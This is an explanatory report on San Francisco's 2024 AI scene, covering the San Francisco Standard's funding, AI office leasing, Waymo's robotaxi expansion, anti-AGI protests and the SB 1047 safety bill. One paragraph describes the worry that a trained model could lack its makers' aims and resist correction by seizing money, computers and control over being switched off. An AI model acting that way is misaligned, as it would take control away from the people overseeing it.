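# San Francisco's AI Scene in 2024, as Reported by the San Francisco Standard

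## What is the San Francisco Standard, and what was the city like as 2024 began?

In 2024 San Francisco was the centre of the American artificial intelligence (AI) industry, but more than a third of its downtown office space was vacant. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, had their headquarters there, and Waymo's driverless taxis operated in the city. Over the year protesters gathered outside OpenAI, California's politicians fought over the AI safety bill SB 1047, and voters replaced Mayor London Breed with Daniel Lurie. The San Francisco Standard, an online local news organisation, covered these events. It had funding from Michael Moritz, a venture capitalist who was active in city politics.

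Moritz, who was born in Wales, started out as a journalist. He ran *Time* magazine's San Francisco bureau and wrote a book about Apple before joining the investment firm Sequoia Capital in 1986, where he was an early backer of Google, PayPal and YouTube. He retired from Sequoia in 2023. When Joe Eskenazi profiled him for Mission Local in October 2024, the Standard had a staff of nearly 60, including 19 editors. Mission Local, a donor-funded competitor, has done much of the reporting on who funds the Standard. The rivalry is a reason to discount its sardonic remarks somewhat, but its facts about money come largely from filings and interviews with the people concerned.

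### From Here/Say to the Standard

The Standard began in January 2021 as Here/Say Media. Its founders were Kanishka Cheng, a former City Hall aide, and Griffin Gaffney, who had worked mostly for technology companies. They ran it as one of two projects of a nonprofit, Civic Action Labs, alongside TogetherSF, a volunteer network that later became a political pressure group.

Civic Action Labs held 501(c)(4) status, a US tax category for "social welfare" groups, which may lobby and need not disclose their donors. Nonprofit newsrooms nearly always choose 501(c)(3), the category for charities. Cheng said in Mission Local's *Who is funding Here/Say Media* (2021) that the group chose 501(c)(4) status so that it could engage in political advocacy later. She would not name the donors, and said she was "not sure that our donors want to be disclosed yet". Here/Say's reporters knew the donors' identities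 but would not name them either.

Cheng had said that knowing the donors might influence how people thought about the work. Ed Wasserman, a former dean of Berkeley's journalism school, argued that if so, readers had more reason to know who the donors were. Sue Cross, who ran the Institute for Nonprofit News, said one could defend keeping donors' names from reporters to spare them a conflict of interest, but that reporters who already knew the names had more reason to share them with the public.

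The secrecy lasted about two months. On 9 March 2021 Here/Say added a line to its website naming Crankstart, the family foundation of Moritz and his wife, the novelist Harriet Heyman, as a funder. The next day the city announced that Crankstart was giving $25 million towards free summer programmes for schoolchildren, which TogetherSF would help to run. In Recode's *How a $25 million donation to help students got ensnared in politics* (2021), Cheng acknowledged that the disclosure was linked to the announcement, saying the founders knew they were about to become more visible and wanted to be more open. Hillary Ronen, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, suspected a political agenda behind TogetherSF, though she conceded she had no hard proof. She persuaded the board, which voted 10 to 1 to delay the programme.

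That August Here/Say announced that it had become an independent for-profit company, with $10 million from Moritz and Heyman. It also hired its first editor-in-chief, Jonathan Weber, who had run technology industry coverage at Reuters (Roush, 2021, *Global tech editor Weber of Reuters joining San Fran startup*). In November it took the name The San Francisco Standard. The new structure resolved the complaint about hidden donors, but funding remained concentrated, with one couple now openly paying for most of the newsroom.

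Weber resigned in October 2022, citing differences with Gaffney, who had become chief executive. Julie Makinen, a former Beijing bureau chief of the *Los Angeles Times*, replaced him in March 2023. She left on 12 April 2024 to care for her parents, according to Mission Local's *San Francisco Standard says goodbye to editor-in-chief* (2024). Two recent hires, executive editor Jon Steinberg and managing editor Jeff Bercovici, took over. Steinberg had come from the technology publication The Information, and Bercovici had been a business editor at the *Los Angeles Times*. For most of the year, then, journalists who knew the technology business well ran the newsroom under Gaffney, who had co-founded TogetherSF.

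### The owner and the newsroom

Here/Say stated its rule on independence in a single sentence, which promised its staff "full creative freedom and journalistic independence" from donors and board. Eskenazi reported in Mission Local that Moritz was later more concrete, telling the Standard's journalists at all-hands meetings that they were free to cover his own activities. Employees told Eskenazi that they had never felt their editorial independence was directly restricted.

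There is decent evidence that they took him at his word. When TogetherSF, by then largely under Moritz's control, submitted a badly drafted measure to rewrite the city charter, the Standard covered the blunder thoroughly. It didn't defer to Mark Farrell, Moritz's choice for mayor, either. I think an earlier case is stronger evidence against the usual suspicion that the Standard leans right on its owner's behalf. In May 2022 its reporters Anna Tong and Josh Koehn used court data to show that the office of Chesa Boudin, the progressive district attorney, had won three drug-dealing convictions in all of 2021, compared with more than 90 under his predecessor in 2018. Voters recalled Boudin the following month. Yet Boudin told Eskenazi that Moritz and Heyman had opposed the recall, though many people around TogetherSF had promoted it.

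Cases in which nobody needs to give an order are harder to judge. In October 2024 Moritz's foundation, Crankstart, and the consultancy McKinsey produced a study of homelessness that reflected poorly on Mayor Breed. Crankstart gave it exclusively to Moritz's news site, the Standard, and Moritz hoped that Farrell, the candidate he backed, would embrace it. Moritz said in his defence that leaking it to the rival *Chronicle* would have been odd and that the *Times* had not wanted it. Both points may be true, but the story still helped Farrell.

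Two months before that, the technology industry made its own complaint. Emily Shugerman of the Standard had written a profile of Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and his wife Felicia, who had gone from giving to Democrats to supporting Donald Trump. Before it appeared, Horowitz attacked the Standard online as a "fake disinformation 'newspaper'" that Moritz was using against a business rival. TechCrunch's *a16z offers social media tips after its founder's attack tweet goes viral* reported Steinberg's reply that he had assigned the article himself. Martin Peers dismissed the accusation in The Information's *Horowitz Promotes San Francisco Standard*, though Steinberg had worked for The Information until shortly before. The Nerd Reich, a newsletter hostile to the technology right and wary of billionaire-owned media, also counted the profile in the Standard's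 favour in *MAGA Ben Horowitz melts down at SF Standard profile*.

Afterwards, Paul Bradley Carr, who wrote opinion columns for the Standard, quit and gave his reasons on his blog. According to Carr in *Back to Basics*, editors had killed a column on billionaires' midlife crises that mentioned Horowitz. They had also turned down one about the new city that Moritz, Marc Andreessen and others wanted to build in Solano County, saying the publication had to pick its battles. He added that the Standard had not run one opinion piece critical of big technology companies or their founders since the quarrel, and that its front page was then leading with a soft interview with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Carr is one aggrieved contributor describing a few weeks. He also said that nobody had told him to leave Moritz's circle alone, that he loved the writers and editors, and that they covered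 the whole city better than the *Chronicle* did. His charge concerns opinion columns and is weak evidence about news reporting. Still, AI companies and their investors are the kind of subject he thought the editors had grown nervous about.

The Standard made AI a larger part of its business after 2024. In June 2025 it bought Charter, a publication about the future of work, and made Charter's chief executive, Kevin Delaney, its editor-in-chief. Underscore SF's *Billionaire-Founded SF Publication Sees Yet Another Editor-in-Chief Step Into Role*, an unfriendly local account of the deal, quoted the Standard's promise of more reporting on AI's effect on jobs and on technology policy. In October 2026 the Standard hired Theo Baker, author of the Stanford exposé *How to Rule the World*, as senior Silicon Valley reporter, to cover AI and the people building it (Roush, 2026, *SF Standard hires Baker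 to cover Silicon Valley*). Moritz still owned the paper that month.

### The city in January 2024

When Makinen led the newsroom at the start of 2024, San Francisco had a bad reputation. Its office workers, a large share of them in technology, had gone home during the pandemic, and many never came back full time. Commentators feared a "doom loop" in which empty offices reduce tax revenue and foot traffic, shops close, services get worse, and more employers leave. Weber, the Standard's first editor, who later wrote a book about the period, recalled in *San Francisco Is Making an AI-Powered Comeback* (2026) that the pandemic had wrecked a vibrant downtown economy, and that homelessness and a deadly fentanyl epidemic had all but overrun the central city. He dated the slow recovery to the autumn of 2024.

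The label was also useful to people with little interest in office leases. Florida Governor Ron DeSantis brought a map purporting to show human waste in San Francisco to a televised debate in November 2023. After the technology executive Bob Lee was stabbed to death in April 2023, pundits took the killing as proof of a surge in street crime, until police arrested a man from the technology world whom Lee knew.

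Meanwhile, new arrivals were renaming parts of the city. Hayes Valley, a neighbourhood west of City Hall, became "Cerebral Valley", where founders in their early twenties shared kitchens and business ideas. "The Arena" meant the Mission, Potrero Hill and parts of the South of Market district. Yujie Zhou, who toured the scene for Mission Local in October 2023, counted about 75 AI events across the city in the previous month. At one evening talk at The Commons, a basement social club on Laguna Street, half the participants sat on the floor with their shoes off, and an engineer presented a browser extension for choosing among AI events. Shack15, in the Ferry Building, charged nearly $2,000 a year and drew investors. At Noisebridge, an anarchist workshop in the Mission, an AI group had more than 400 members, though its founder had just suspended the weekly meetings, partly to look for a job.

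Many of these people had only just switched from cryptocurrency, and most were too new to the city to follow its politics. Mayor Breed and the venture capitalists still embraced their industry as San Francisco's saviour. This was an ambitious hope, because people in shared houses and basement clubs rent very little office space.

The large tenants made the models that many of the newcomers built on. OpenAI, founded in San Francisco in 2015, set off the boom when it released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Its declared goal is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Former OpenAI employees, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021 with an emphasis on safety. Anthropic makes the Claude models.

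Some people, including some who run these companies, think that AI of that kind could be catastrophic. They worry that it might not have the aims its makers intended, because engineers train a large model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, and a model can score well without having those aims. In a 2024 chatbot such a fault usually meant a bad answer, but in a system that could out-plan people it might be impossible to correct, because a system can achieve almost any aim more easily if it controls money and computers and nobody can switch it off. Another worry is misuse, for instance by someone who wants help making a biological weapon. Competition makes both risks worse, since each company fears falling behind if it stops to test. In May 2023, Altman and Dario Amodei signed a one-sentence public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics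 and nuclear war. Sceptics answered that the argument assumed abilities no existing system had, and that it drew attention away from harms already happening.

### "SF is back"

By February 2024, some commentators were disputing the talk of San Francisco's decline. On the 12th, *The Economist* published an article headlined "How San Francisco staged a surprising comeback". A reader on the left-leaning forum Democratic Underground shared it under the title *San Francisco is back. Magats can eat (Harlan) crow!* The title, which insults Trump's supporters, was plainly a retort in a national political dispute as well as a claim about the city. A week later, *San Francisco* (2024), a post on the local blog Views by the Bay, noted that politicians and "other cheerleaders" were declaring the decline over, and conceded that they might be right. It cited a press report that investors and executives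 who had left during the pandemic had lost their bet on other cities. The report named Keith Rabois among those who had left.

That report's headline, "Tech Leaders Fled San Francisco During the Pandemic. Now, They're Coming Back", also provoked the technology writer M.G. Siegler. In *There and Back Again, a San Francisco Tale*, he joked that San Francisco was back, would be over again in three to five years, and would then be back again. He blamed the press's habit of building things up to knock them down. He thought the city would always be the key technology hub.

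Michael Hiltzik gave figures supporting that view on 29 February in the Los Angeles Times' *They say San Francisco is coming back as a tech hub* (2024). Companies in San Francisco raised nearly $31 billion in venture capital in 2022, and those in the whole Bay Area raised $61 billion, or 35% of the national total. Companies in Florida raised $2.6 billion and those in Texas $2.4 billion. Venture funding fell everywhere in 2023, and about a third of what remained went to AI. Hiltzik attributed the region's staying power to its universities, its specialised lawyers and financiers, and a workforce that moves easily between firms, so that each bust leaves behind what the next boom needs. Miami, by contrast, had bet on cryptocurrency and had little left when the exchange FTX collapsed.

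This is a strong answer to the story of a technology exodus, but a much weaker one to the doom loop, which was about offices, shops and tax receipts. A start-up can raise a fortune and employ only a dozen people. Hiltzik treated even the closure of the big Macy's store on Union Square, which the company announced that same week, as part of a national retreat involving 150 stores. That was true, but Union Square was still losing the store. One of his own examples, Collective Health, manages employers' health plans. It had moved its headquarters back to downtown San Francisco, where its managers found offices cheaper than elsewhere in the Bay Area, but only about 120 of its 783 employees worked in the city.

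## How did AI companies change the city's offices and streets?

In 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic leased far more office space than a typical start-up needs. That October, OpenAI subleased two buildings from Uber in Mission Bay, a district on the eastern waterfront. The buildings totaled 486,600 square feet, making the deal the largest office lease in the Bay Area since before the pandemic, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Leaves The Headquarters Where Elon Musk Paid Its Rent*. Anthropic leased about 230,000 square feet the same year. Other AI companies took much less space. Fortune's *OpenAI seals San Francisco office space deal* (2023) listed Hive AI with 57,117 square feet and Tome AI with 16,887.

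In February 2024, Alexander Quinn of the property brokerage JLL gave an optimistic view of the office market in *The AI hypefest might just save San Francisco from its office space* (Botros, 2024). He said AI companies had leased 3.9 million square feet in the city by the end of 2023, up by half from a year earlier, and he expected the figure to reach 12.5 million by the end of the decade. He also said, "I think we've found our bottom now," but vacancy kept rising until the autumn.

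### OpenAI's year in property

In August 2024 OpenAI moved out of its headquarters in the Mission, a former trunk factory called the Pioneer Building. An entity tied to Elon Musk offered the building for sublease. Musk had co-founded OpenAI, left it in 2018 and was now suing it. His lawyers had written in court papers that he was paying the rent. An unnamed source told the *San Francisco Business Times* that OpenAI left because Musk's new company, xAI, competed with it. OpenAI denied this and said it had outgrown the space. Growth alone could explain the move, since OpenAI had about 400 people at that address in early 2023 and more than 1,000 employees by September 2024, according to CoStar News' *OpenAI ramps up San Francisco expansion with latest full-building lease* (2024). But the brokerage Kidder Mathews did record xAI subleasing 37,104 square feet of the building, at 3180 18th Street,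 in October.

OpenAI's next deal was much bigger. In September it agreed to sublease all six storeys of 550 Terry Francois Boulevard in Mission Bay, once the headquarters of the clothing chain Old Navy. The *Business Times* reported the deal first. The Real Deal's *OpenAI subleases 350K sf building in San Francisco's Mission Bay* recounted that the Standard also reported it, citing an unnamed source who called it the biggest office lease of the year. CoStar's data confirmed this. The previous largest, by the data-labelling company Scale AI, was for 180,000 square feet.

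Reports disagree on the building's size. Hoodline (2025), a local news site, attributed a figure of 350,000 square feet to the Standard, and The Real Deal gave 350,000 in its headline but 315,000 in the article. The smaller figure is correct. The developer DivcoWest bought the building in 2022 for $356 million, or $1,130 a square foot, which works out to about 315,000 square feet. Reports also differ on the type of deal. The Real Deal said the Standard had described a sublease, while CoStar News described a lease that OpenAI negotiated with DivcoWest, the owner.

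Both trade publications then credited OpenAI with about a million square feet in the city. That seems too high for 2024. Its three Mission Bay buildings totaled 801,600 square feet, and as late as February 2026 The Real Deal's *Bay Area attracts 14 of US largest office leases in 2025* (2026) projected that another 250,000 would bring the company to roughly a million.

### One per cent of the empty space

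The 315,000 square feet that OpenAI leased in 2024 equaled about 1% of the office space that had been empty in San Francisco in the third quarter of 2023. That is too little to support the view, held by some people in the property business, that OpenAI's leases were a cornerstone of the city's rebound. The Real Deal's *Office vacancy in San Francisco reaches a record high of 34%* (2023) cites the brokerage CBRE, which counted 87.6 million square feet of offices in the city that quarter, of which 33.9%, or 29.7 million square feet, was vacant.

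CBRE put the city's office vacancy rate at 36.9% in the third quarter of 2024. If the total stock had not changed, 32.3 million square feet stood empty, and OpenAI's new building was still equal to only about 1% of that space. Kidder Mathews reported a lower vacancy rate, 31.0% at the end of the year, because it counts a larger set of buildings, totaling 104 million square feet. Its figure for empty space was almost the same, at 32.2 million square feet.

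AI companies together leased about 1.6 million square feet in 2024, equal to only 5% of the city's vacant office space. That was 21% of all the space leased that year, according to The Real Deal's *Tech office leasing jumps 17% in SF, half driven by AI firms* (2024). CBRE's preliminary count put the total at 7.6 million square feet. Most AI companies took less than 10,000 square feet each.

Vacancy could rise while companies were signing leases on that scale because the leasing total included renewals, and many of the companies signing already occupied the space. Lyft's renewal near Mission Bay in December 2024 added 170,027 square feet to the year's total, even though the company was cutting its space there by more than half, according to the property company McCarthy Cook's *Sierra Inks San Francisco's Largest Office Lease of 2025*.

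Brokers therefore also track net absorption, the change in occupied space after subtracting move-outs from move-ins. Kidder Mathews recorded 5.85 million square feet of leasing in 2024 but net absorption of minus 661,651 square feet, meaning companies occupied less space in San Francisco at the end of the year than at the start. The loss was much smaller than the 7.2 million square feet lost in 2023, and it varied widely by area. Mission Bay and neighbouring China Basin gained about 370,000 square feet, while the South Financial District lost 1.23 million. AI was the only sector expanding, and other employers were still shrinking as their old leases ran out.

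The last quarter of 2024 brought the city's first gain in occupied office space since 2019, of 179,388 square feet. Mission Bay and China Basin gained 306,409, so occupied space in the rest of the city was still shrinking. OpenAI's new building very probably accounts for most of the gain in those two neighborhoods. If so, the citywide figure was positive because of a single tenant, which shows both OpenAI's weight in the market and how thin the recovery was. Kidder Mathews estimated that the city would need four or five years to return to its old vacancy rate at the current pace of leasing, but expected it to take much longer.

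### The offices fill, and rents rise

The optimists were right about the direction of AI leasing, though, and by 2026 they were right about the amount as well. AI companies leased 2.5 million square feet in 2025, according to GlobeSt's *Anthropic signs for 484K SF at Blackstone JV San Francisco buildings* (2026). GlobeSt also reported in early February 2026 that Anthropic had leased all of 300 and 342 Howard Street, a total of 484,000 square feet, in addition to about 350,000 it already had on the same street. In March, OpenAI's sublease of about 280,000 square feet at the former Dropbox headquarters became public. The Real Deal's *OpenAI inks another Mission Bay lease* (2026) reported that the sublease brought the company's total to more than one million square feet, all in Mission Bay.

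Occupied office space in the city grew by 2.3 million square feet in the first quarter of 2026, the strongest quarter on record. CBRE's *San Francisco Office Figures Q1 2026* (2026) credited Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI tenants with the largest gains. CBRE's vacancy rate was down to 29.2% by the middle of the year. Kidder Mathews' *San Francisco Office Market Report* (2026) put vacancy at 26.0% in the third quarter, compared with 31.0% at the end of 2024. AI companies now occupy 8.75 million square feet, according to CRE Daily's *San Francisco Office Leasing Surges*, so Quinn's forecast of 12.5 million by 2030 no longer looks unrealistic.

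A quarter of the city's offices are still empty, compared with 7.3% before the pandemic, and the vacancies are unevenly spread. In PwC's *Markets to Watch* (2026), the brokerage Cushman & Wakefield reported third-quarter vacancy rates of 8.5% in Mission Bay, 13.4% in the best downtown towers and 35.2% in the worst ones. An owner of one of the worst towers might reasonably say that the doom loop has not ended.

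The boom has been expensive for apartment renters. Cushman & Wakefield found that rents rose 15.6% in a year and that only 3.2% of apartments stood vacant, compared with 14% at the worst point after 2020. Rents rose even though the city's population was barely growing. Part of the reason must be that builders had finished no new apartment blocks for three quarters in a row. Another part is probably the money flowing into AI. San Francisco companies raised about $281.5 billion in venture capital in the first nine months of 2026, nearly all of it for AI and about nine times their total for all of 2022. Some of that reaches employees as salaries, and employees with more to spend can bid up rents on a fixed stock of homes even if there are no more of them than before. It is hard to say how much of the rent increase this explains.

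### Waymo's expansion in 2024

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, was responsible for nearly all the change AI companies brought to the city's streets. It runs robotaxis, cars that carry paying passengers with no human driver. Two state agencies regulate robotaxis, and cities cannot veto their decisions. California's Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether the cars may use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry passengers for a fare.

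The Commission's most important decision for San Francisco came on 10 August 2023, when it allowed Waymo and its competitor Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, to sell driverless rides throughout the city at all hours, with no limit on the number of cars. In October a Cruise car ran over and dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had just hit. Cruise suspended its service, leaving Waymo alone in the market. The city sued the Commission in December, arguing that it had approved the driverless service despite "hundreds of safety incidents", according to the Washington Examiner's *San Francisco sues California commission for allowing self-driving vehicle expansion* (2024).

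In 2024 the state had to decide how far beyond San Francisco Waymo could expand. On 19 January the company asked for permission to charge for rides in parts of Los Angeles and farther down the Peninsula, the string of suburbs south of San Francisco. The request was still pending on the night of 10 February, when a crowd surrounded a Waymo car during Lunar New Year celebrations in the city's Chinatown. People broke the windows and threw a firework inside, and the car burned. Fortune (2024) described a video in which onlookers cheered as someone attacked the windows with a skateboard.

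Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's expansion on 1 March. *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0002* (2024) describes the objections and explains why staff rejected them. Five bodies protested, including San Mateo County, the Los Angeles transport department, San Francisco's taxi workers and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), the city's transport planning agency. The SFCTA wanted the commissioners to vote formally and to let the service grow only in steps. Waymo replied that its opponents were reopening questions the Commission had already decided, and that none of them had found a fault in its passenger safety plan. Waymo also had 81 letters of support, including from disability groups, chambers of commerce and Mothers Against Drunk Driving.

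Staff agreed with Waymo. Under the Commission's rules, they had to judge only whether the revised safety plan, which covers matters such as how riders get help during a trip, met existing requirements. The DMV was responsible for regulating driving safety, and local control was left to a future rulemaking. Staff probably read the rules correctly, but as a result the case did not address the cities' main question, whether they should have any say over the number of robotaxis on their streets.

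The city also lost in the legislature. State senator Dave Cortese's bill, SB 915, would have let cities limit the number, hours and location of robotaxis. *California Approves Waymo's Expansion Beyond San Francisco*, a *Chronicle* story carried by Government Technology, reported that he withdrew the bill in June because an Assembly committee wanted to remove local control, which was its purpose. The commissioners upheld their staff's decision the same week, on 20 June.

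Five days later, Waymo ended its waiting list and opened the San Francisco service to everyone. Nearly 300,000 people had signed up by then, Waymo (2024) announced. Its cars made 77,000 trips in the city in January and more than 312,000 in August, according to KTVU's *Waymo ridership skyrocketed in SF this year*. The SFCTA counted 400,731 trips in December across all driverless operators. Waymo's paid rides across all its cities rose from 50,000 a week in May to over 150,000 by the end of the year.

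Waymo needed more parking as its fleet grew, and in July it began using a lot at 350 Second Street, in the South of Market district, where its cars waited between trips. *Self-Driving Waymos Keep Honking At Each Other* (Kothari, 2024) explained that the cars honk when something comes too close, which in a crowded lot was usually another Waymo. The noise peaked at about four in the morning. NBC Bay Area reported the neighbours' complaints in August, and SFist's *Waymos Infuriating SoMa Neighborhood With Cacophony of 4 AM Horn Honking* (2024) spread the story.

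### Two sets of safety figures

The city and Waymo both used safety data to argue their case, but their data measured different things. According to the SFCTA's *Autonomous Vehicle Update* (2023), the city had recorded more than 600 incidents by September 2023 in which driverless cars interfered with traffic, public transport or emergency crews. Cruise and Waymo had driven about four million driverless miles in San Francisco by then, so there was about one recorded incident every 6,700 miles. This rate is weak evidence about Waymo in 2024, when Cruise was gone, because the city did not separate the two companies' incidents and Cruise had driven three million of the four million miles.

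In a letter to the SFCTA's board in November 2024, Waymo compared its crashes over 25 million driverless miles in all its cities with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance. It reported 81% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off, 72% fewer that caused injury and 57% fewer that the police recorded. Waymo did the analysis itself, but published the data so that outsiders could repeat it. The injury figures are impressive. Waymo also stated in the letter that it was already reducing deaths, but 25 million miles is far too few to show that. The national average is 1.33 deaths per 100 million miles, a figure the SFCTA uses in its *Conceptual Safety-Focused Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Permitting Framework* (2025). That is about one death per 75 million miles, so having no deaths over 25 million would prove very little.

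Crash rates also don't address the city's complaint, because a robotaxi can do harm without hitting anyone, for example by stopping in front of a fire engine. The SFCTA's *Update on AV Operations & Regulatory Developments* (2024) lists as its top concerns such stops and cars' failure to respond properly to people directing traffic. Waymo replied that its cars got past emergency scenes hundreds of times a day and that it had trained 1,765 of the city's first responders. The city made some progress on these problems. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1777, which sets standards for how the cars deal with emergency crews, though he vetoed a separate bill on data reporting. In November 2024 the Commission began to require companies to report stoppages, which should eventually give the city and the companies the same data.

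In May 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened a preliminary investigation of Waymo over dozens of incidents, including single-vehicle crashes and possible traffic violations, according to Silicon UK's *Waymo Opens Autonomous Ride Hailing Taxi To All San Fran Residents*.

### The airport and the Teamsters

San Francisco did have power over Waymo's access to San Francisco International Airport, which the city owns and operates. Waymo badly wanted to serve the airport, since airport trips are good business for taxi companies. In September 2023 the airport refused even to let Waymo map its roads. *Waymo Wants to Expand Self-Driving Taxis at San Francisco Airport* (Hope, 2024) reported in July 2024 that the company was trying again, but that the airport wanted it to gain more experience first, citing emails that TechCrunch had obtained. By 23 August the airport had changed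 its mind about mapping. Its director of landside operations wrote to Waymo that it was "indeed moving forward", according to emails that Mission Local published.

The Teamsters, a union that represents delivery and freight drivers, then asked the city's Ethics Commission to investigate Waymo, alleging that the company's employees had met airport officials without registering as lobbyists. "These things should be nowhere near an airport," said Peter Finn, a Teamsters vice president, in AJOT's *Teamsters charge Waymo with violating San Francisco anti-corruption law*.

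Waymo and the city reached an agreement over the airport in March 2025, under Mayor Lurie. Waymo got a 30-day permit to map the airport, agreed to share some data with the city and accepted a ban on using driverless vehicles to move commercial goods there. Mission Local reported that the Teamsters dropped their opposition in return for the ban, and Finn now praised a "commonsense implementation" of the technology. The union had spoken mainly about safety, but since it settled for a limit on freight, delivery jobs were probably its chief concern at the airport. In September 2025 the city announced a further permit, under which Waymo would test at the airport first and carry paying passengers later.

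Conflict continued elsewhere in the city. On 2 March 2026, the Teamsters rallied with firefighters, city workers and Uber and Lyft drivers to demand that Waymo's cars leave the streets until the authorities could guarantee safety and jobs, according to SEIU 1021's *Uber and Lyft drivers join freight, delivery, and San Francisco city*. By June, Waymo was providing 315,000 paid trips a week in California alone, according to The Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*. That was more than twice its weekly total across all its cities at the end of 2024.

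On 14 August 2026 the state let Waymo expand again, into more of Northern and Southern California. San Diego's transit agency had asked for local control and objected that the cars could shut down and block its buses and trolleys, citing a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 as an example. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) found that the objections concerned wider policy and that this was not the place to raise them, much the same answer San Francisco had received in March 2024.

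## Who fought over AI safety in San Francisco, and what did they win?

Two campaigns tried to restrain San Francisco's AI companies in 2024, and both failed that year. Small groups of protesters told OpenAI to stop building AGI, but it continued. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco got the safety bill SB 1047 through the legislature, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Newsom signed Wiener's weaker replacement bill in 2025, and San Francisco's voters elected Wiener to Congress in November 2026.

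### The protests at OpenAI

On the evening of Monday 12 February 2024, dozens of people rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters as employees were leaving work. PauseAI and No AGI had organised the protest. PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants companies to halt the most advanced AI development until they can make it safe. Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, runs its separate American organisation from Berkeley. No AGI, headed by former electrical engineering technician Sam Kirchner, opposed building AGI at all.

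The protesters were responding to OpenAI's decision in January to delete a ban on military uses from its usage policy. Days later, news came out that the company had taken on the Pentagon as a client. The protesters demanded that OpenAI end that relationship and accept no military clients. Elmore told VentureBeat that OpenAI kept going back on its promises. Altman had boasted in June 2023 that the board could fire him, but when it did so that November, he was back within days. "Self governance is not enough for these companies," she said. Her argument is good even for people who don't fear AGI, because a company can rewrite its own policy whenever the policy becomes inconvenient.

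Kirchner also objected to what he called the "psychological threat" of AGI. He thought that if AGI did everyone's work, people would lose much of what gives their lives meaning, even if the machines never harmed anyone. He wanted researchers to work on whole brain emulation, or reproducing a human brain in software. PauseAI made a similar point in its rally notice, of which Longterm Wiki has a copy.

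Jobs were also the main subject of a smaller protest in July, when five people from labour groups stood outside a house linked to Altman. According to Local News Matters (2024), they wanted AI companies to publish research on how each product would affect workers before releasing it, and to pay the writers and artists whose work they use for training. One speaker proposed turning the companies into workers' co-operatives, and another criticised Waymo.

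By the autumn Kirchner had founded a new group, Stop AI, with Guido Reichstadter, who had climbed a Washington bridge in 2022 to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. Both men had been involved in PauseAI until they pushed for illegal civil disobedience, which PauseAI rejects. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman (2026) in *Pause AI and Stop AI*.

The two groups also disagreed about how much time was left. PauseAI is trying to persuade voters and legislators, which takes years, and arrests could put many of them off. Wynd Kaufmyn, a Stop AI member who taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years, told reporters in 2025 that the group saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. A few days in jail would seem minor to someone who believes that, though blocking a door may not reduce the risk.

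Stop AI members blocked the road outside an OpenAI building on Third Street on 12 September 2024, then the entrance to OpenAI's offices at 575 Florida Street on 24 September and 21 October, according to the group's notice of the trial that followed. Before the October sit-in, the organisers announced that they expected the police to arrest them, would return to the gate after each release, and would eventually put their case to a jury. Prosecutors charged Kirchner and Reichstadter over all three blockades.

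When it announced the sit-in, the group put the chance of AGI causing human extinction above 99%, arguing that nobody can prove such a system would stay safe. The lack of proof is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that disaster is nearly certain, and few people who worry about AI would accept the figure.

### Stop AI in court

The first trial date was 6 January 2025, but the case continued past it. On 22 February, Stop AI members chained the front doors of OpenAI's new headquarters in Mission Bay and sat down in front of them. Police arrested three people, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. It was a Saturday and the offices were closed, so the blockade can hardly have delayed any work. Later that year, Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a meeting with Dario Amodei. He gave up after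 30 days without a reply.

In November 2025 a member of the defence team served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. The group made national news, but the court threw out the subpoena a few weeks later. On 21 November OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after callers told police that Kirchner was threatening to murder people there. Stop AI said he had assaulted a fellow member and that it feared he might get a weapon, KQED reported. Kirchner missed a court hearing the same day, then disappeared, and was still missing in April 2026.

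In 2026, Kaufmyn became the first member to stand trial in San Francisco, over the chained doors. Before the trial, she said her lawyer would argue necessity, a defence that excuses breaking the law to prevent a greater harm, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and one of the best-known researchers to warn about AI, testified as an expert witness. The jury convicted her on all four misdemeanour counts. Prosecutors stressed that police had offered to let the protest continue a few feet away on the public pavement, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*.

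The judge dismissed one count on free-speech grounds and sentenced Kaufmyn to two weeks in jail, of which she would serve one. In Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, Kaufmyn said the group was turning its attention from the companies to City Hall, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies".

Lawful protest had meanwhile grown but was still small. Nearly 200 people marched from Anthropic's offices to those of OpenAI and xAI in March 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026). They asked each company to commit to pausing if all the other leading developers did too, which is easier to accept than stopping alone. In April a man allegedly tried to firebomb Altman's home. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been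 a member.

### What SB 1047 would have required

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, five days before the first rally at OpenAI. The bill set a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations for training a model. That much computing would cost more than $100 million, and no existing system had used it, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*.

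Before starting to train a model of that size, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and build in a way to shut the model down completely. The developer would then have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or attack vital infrastructure. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, also lists annual audits and a duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would have given legal protection to employees who reported dangers, and it included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

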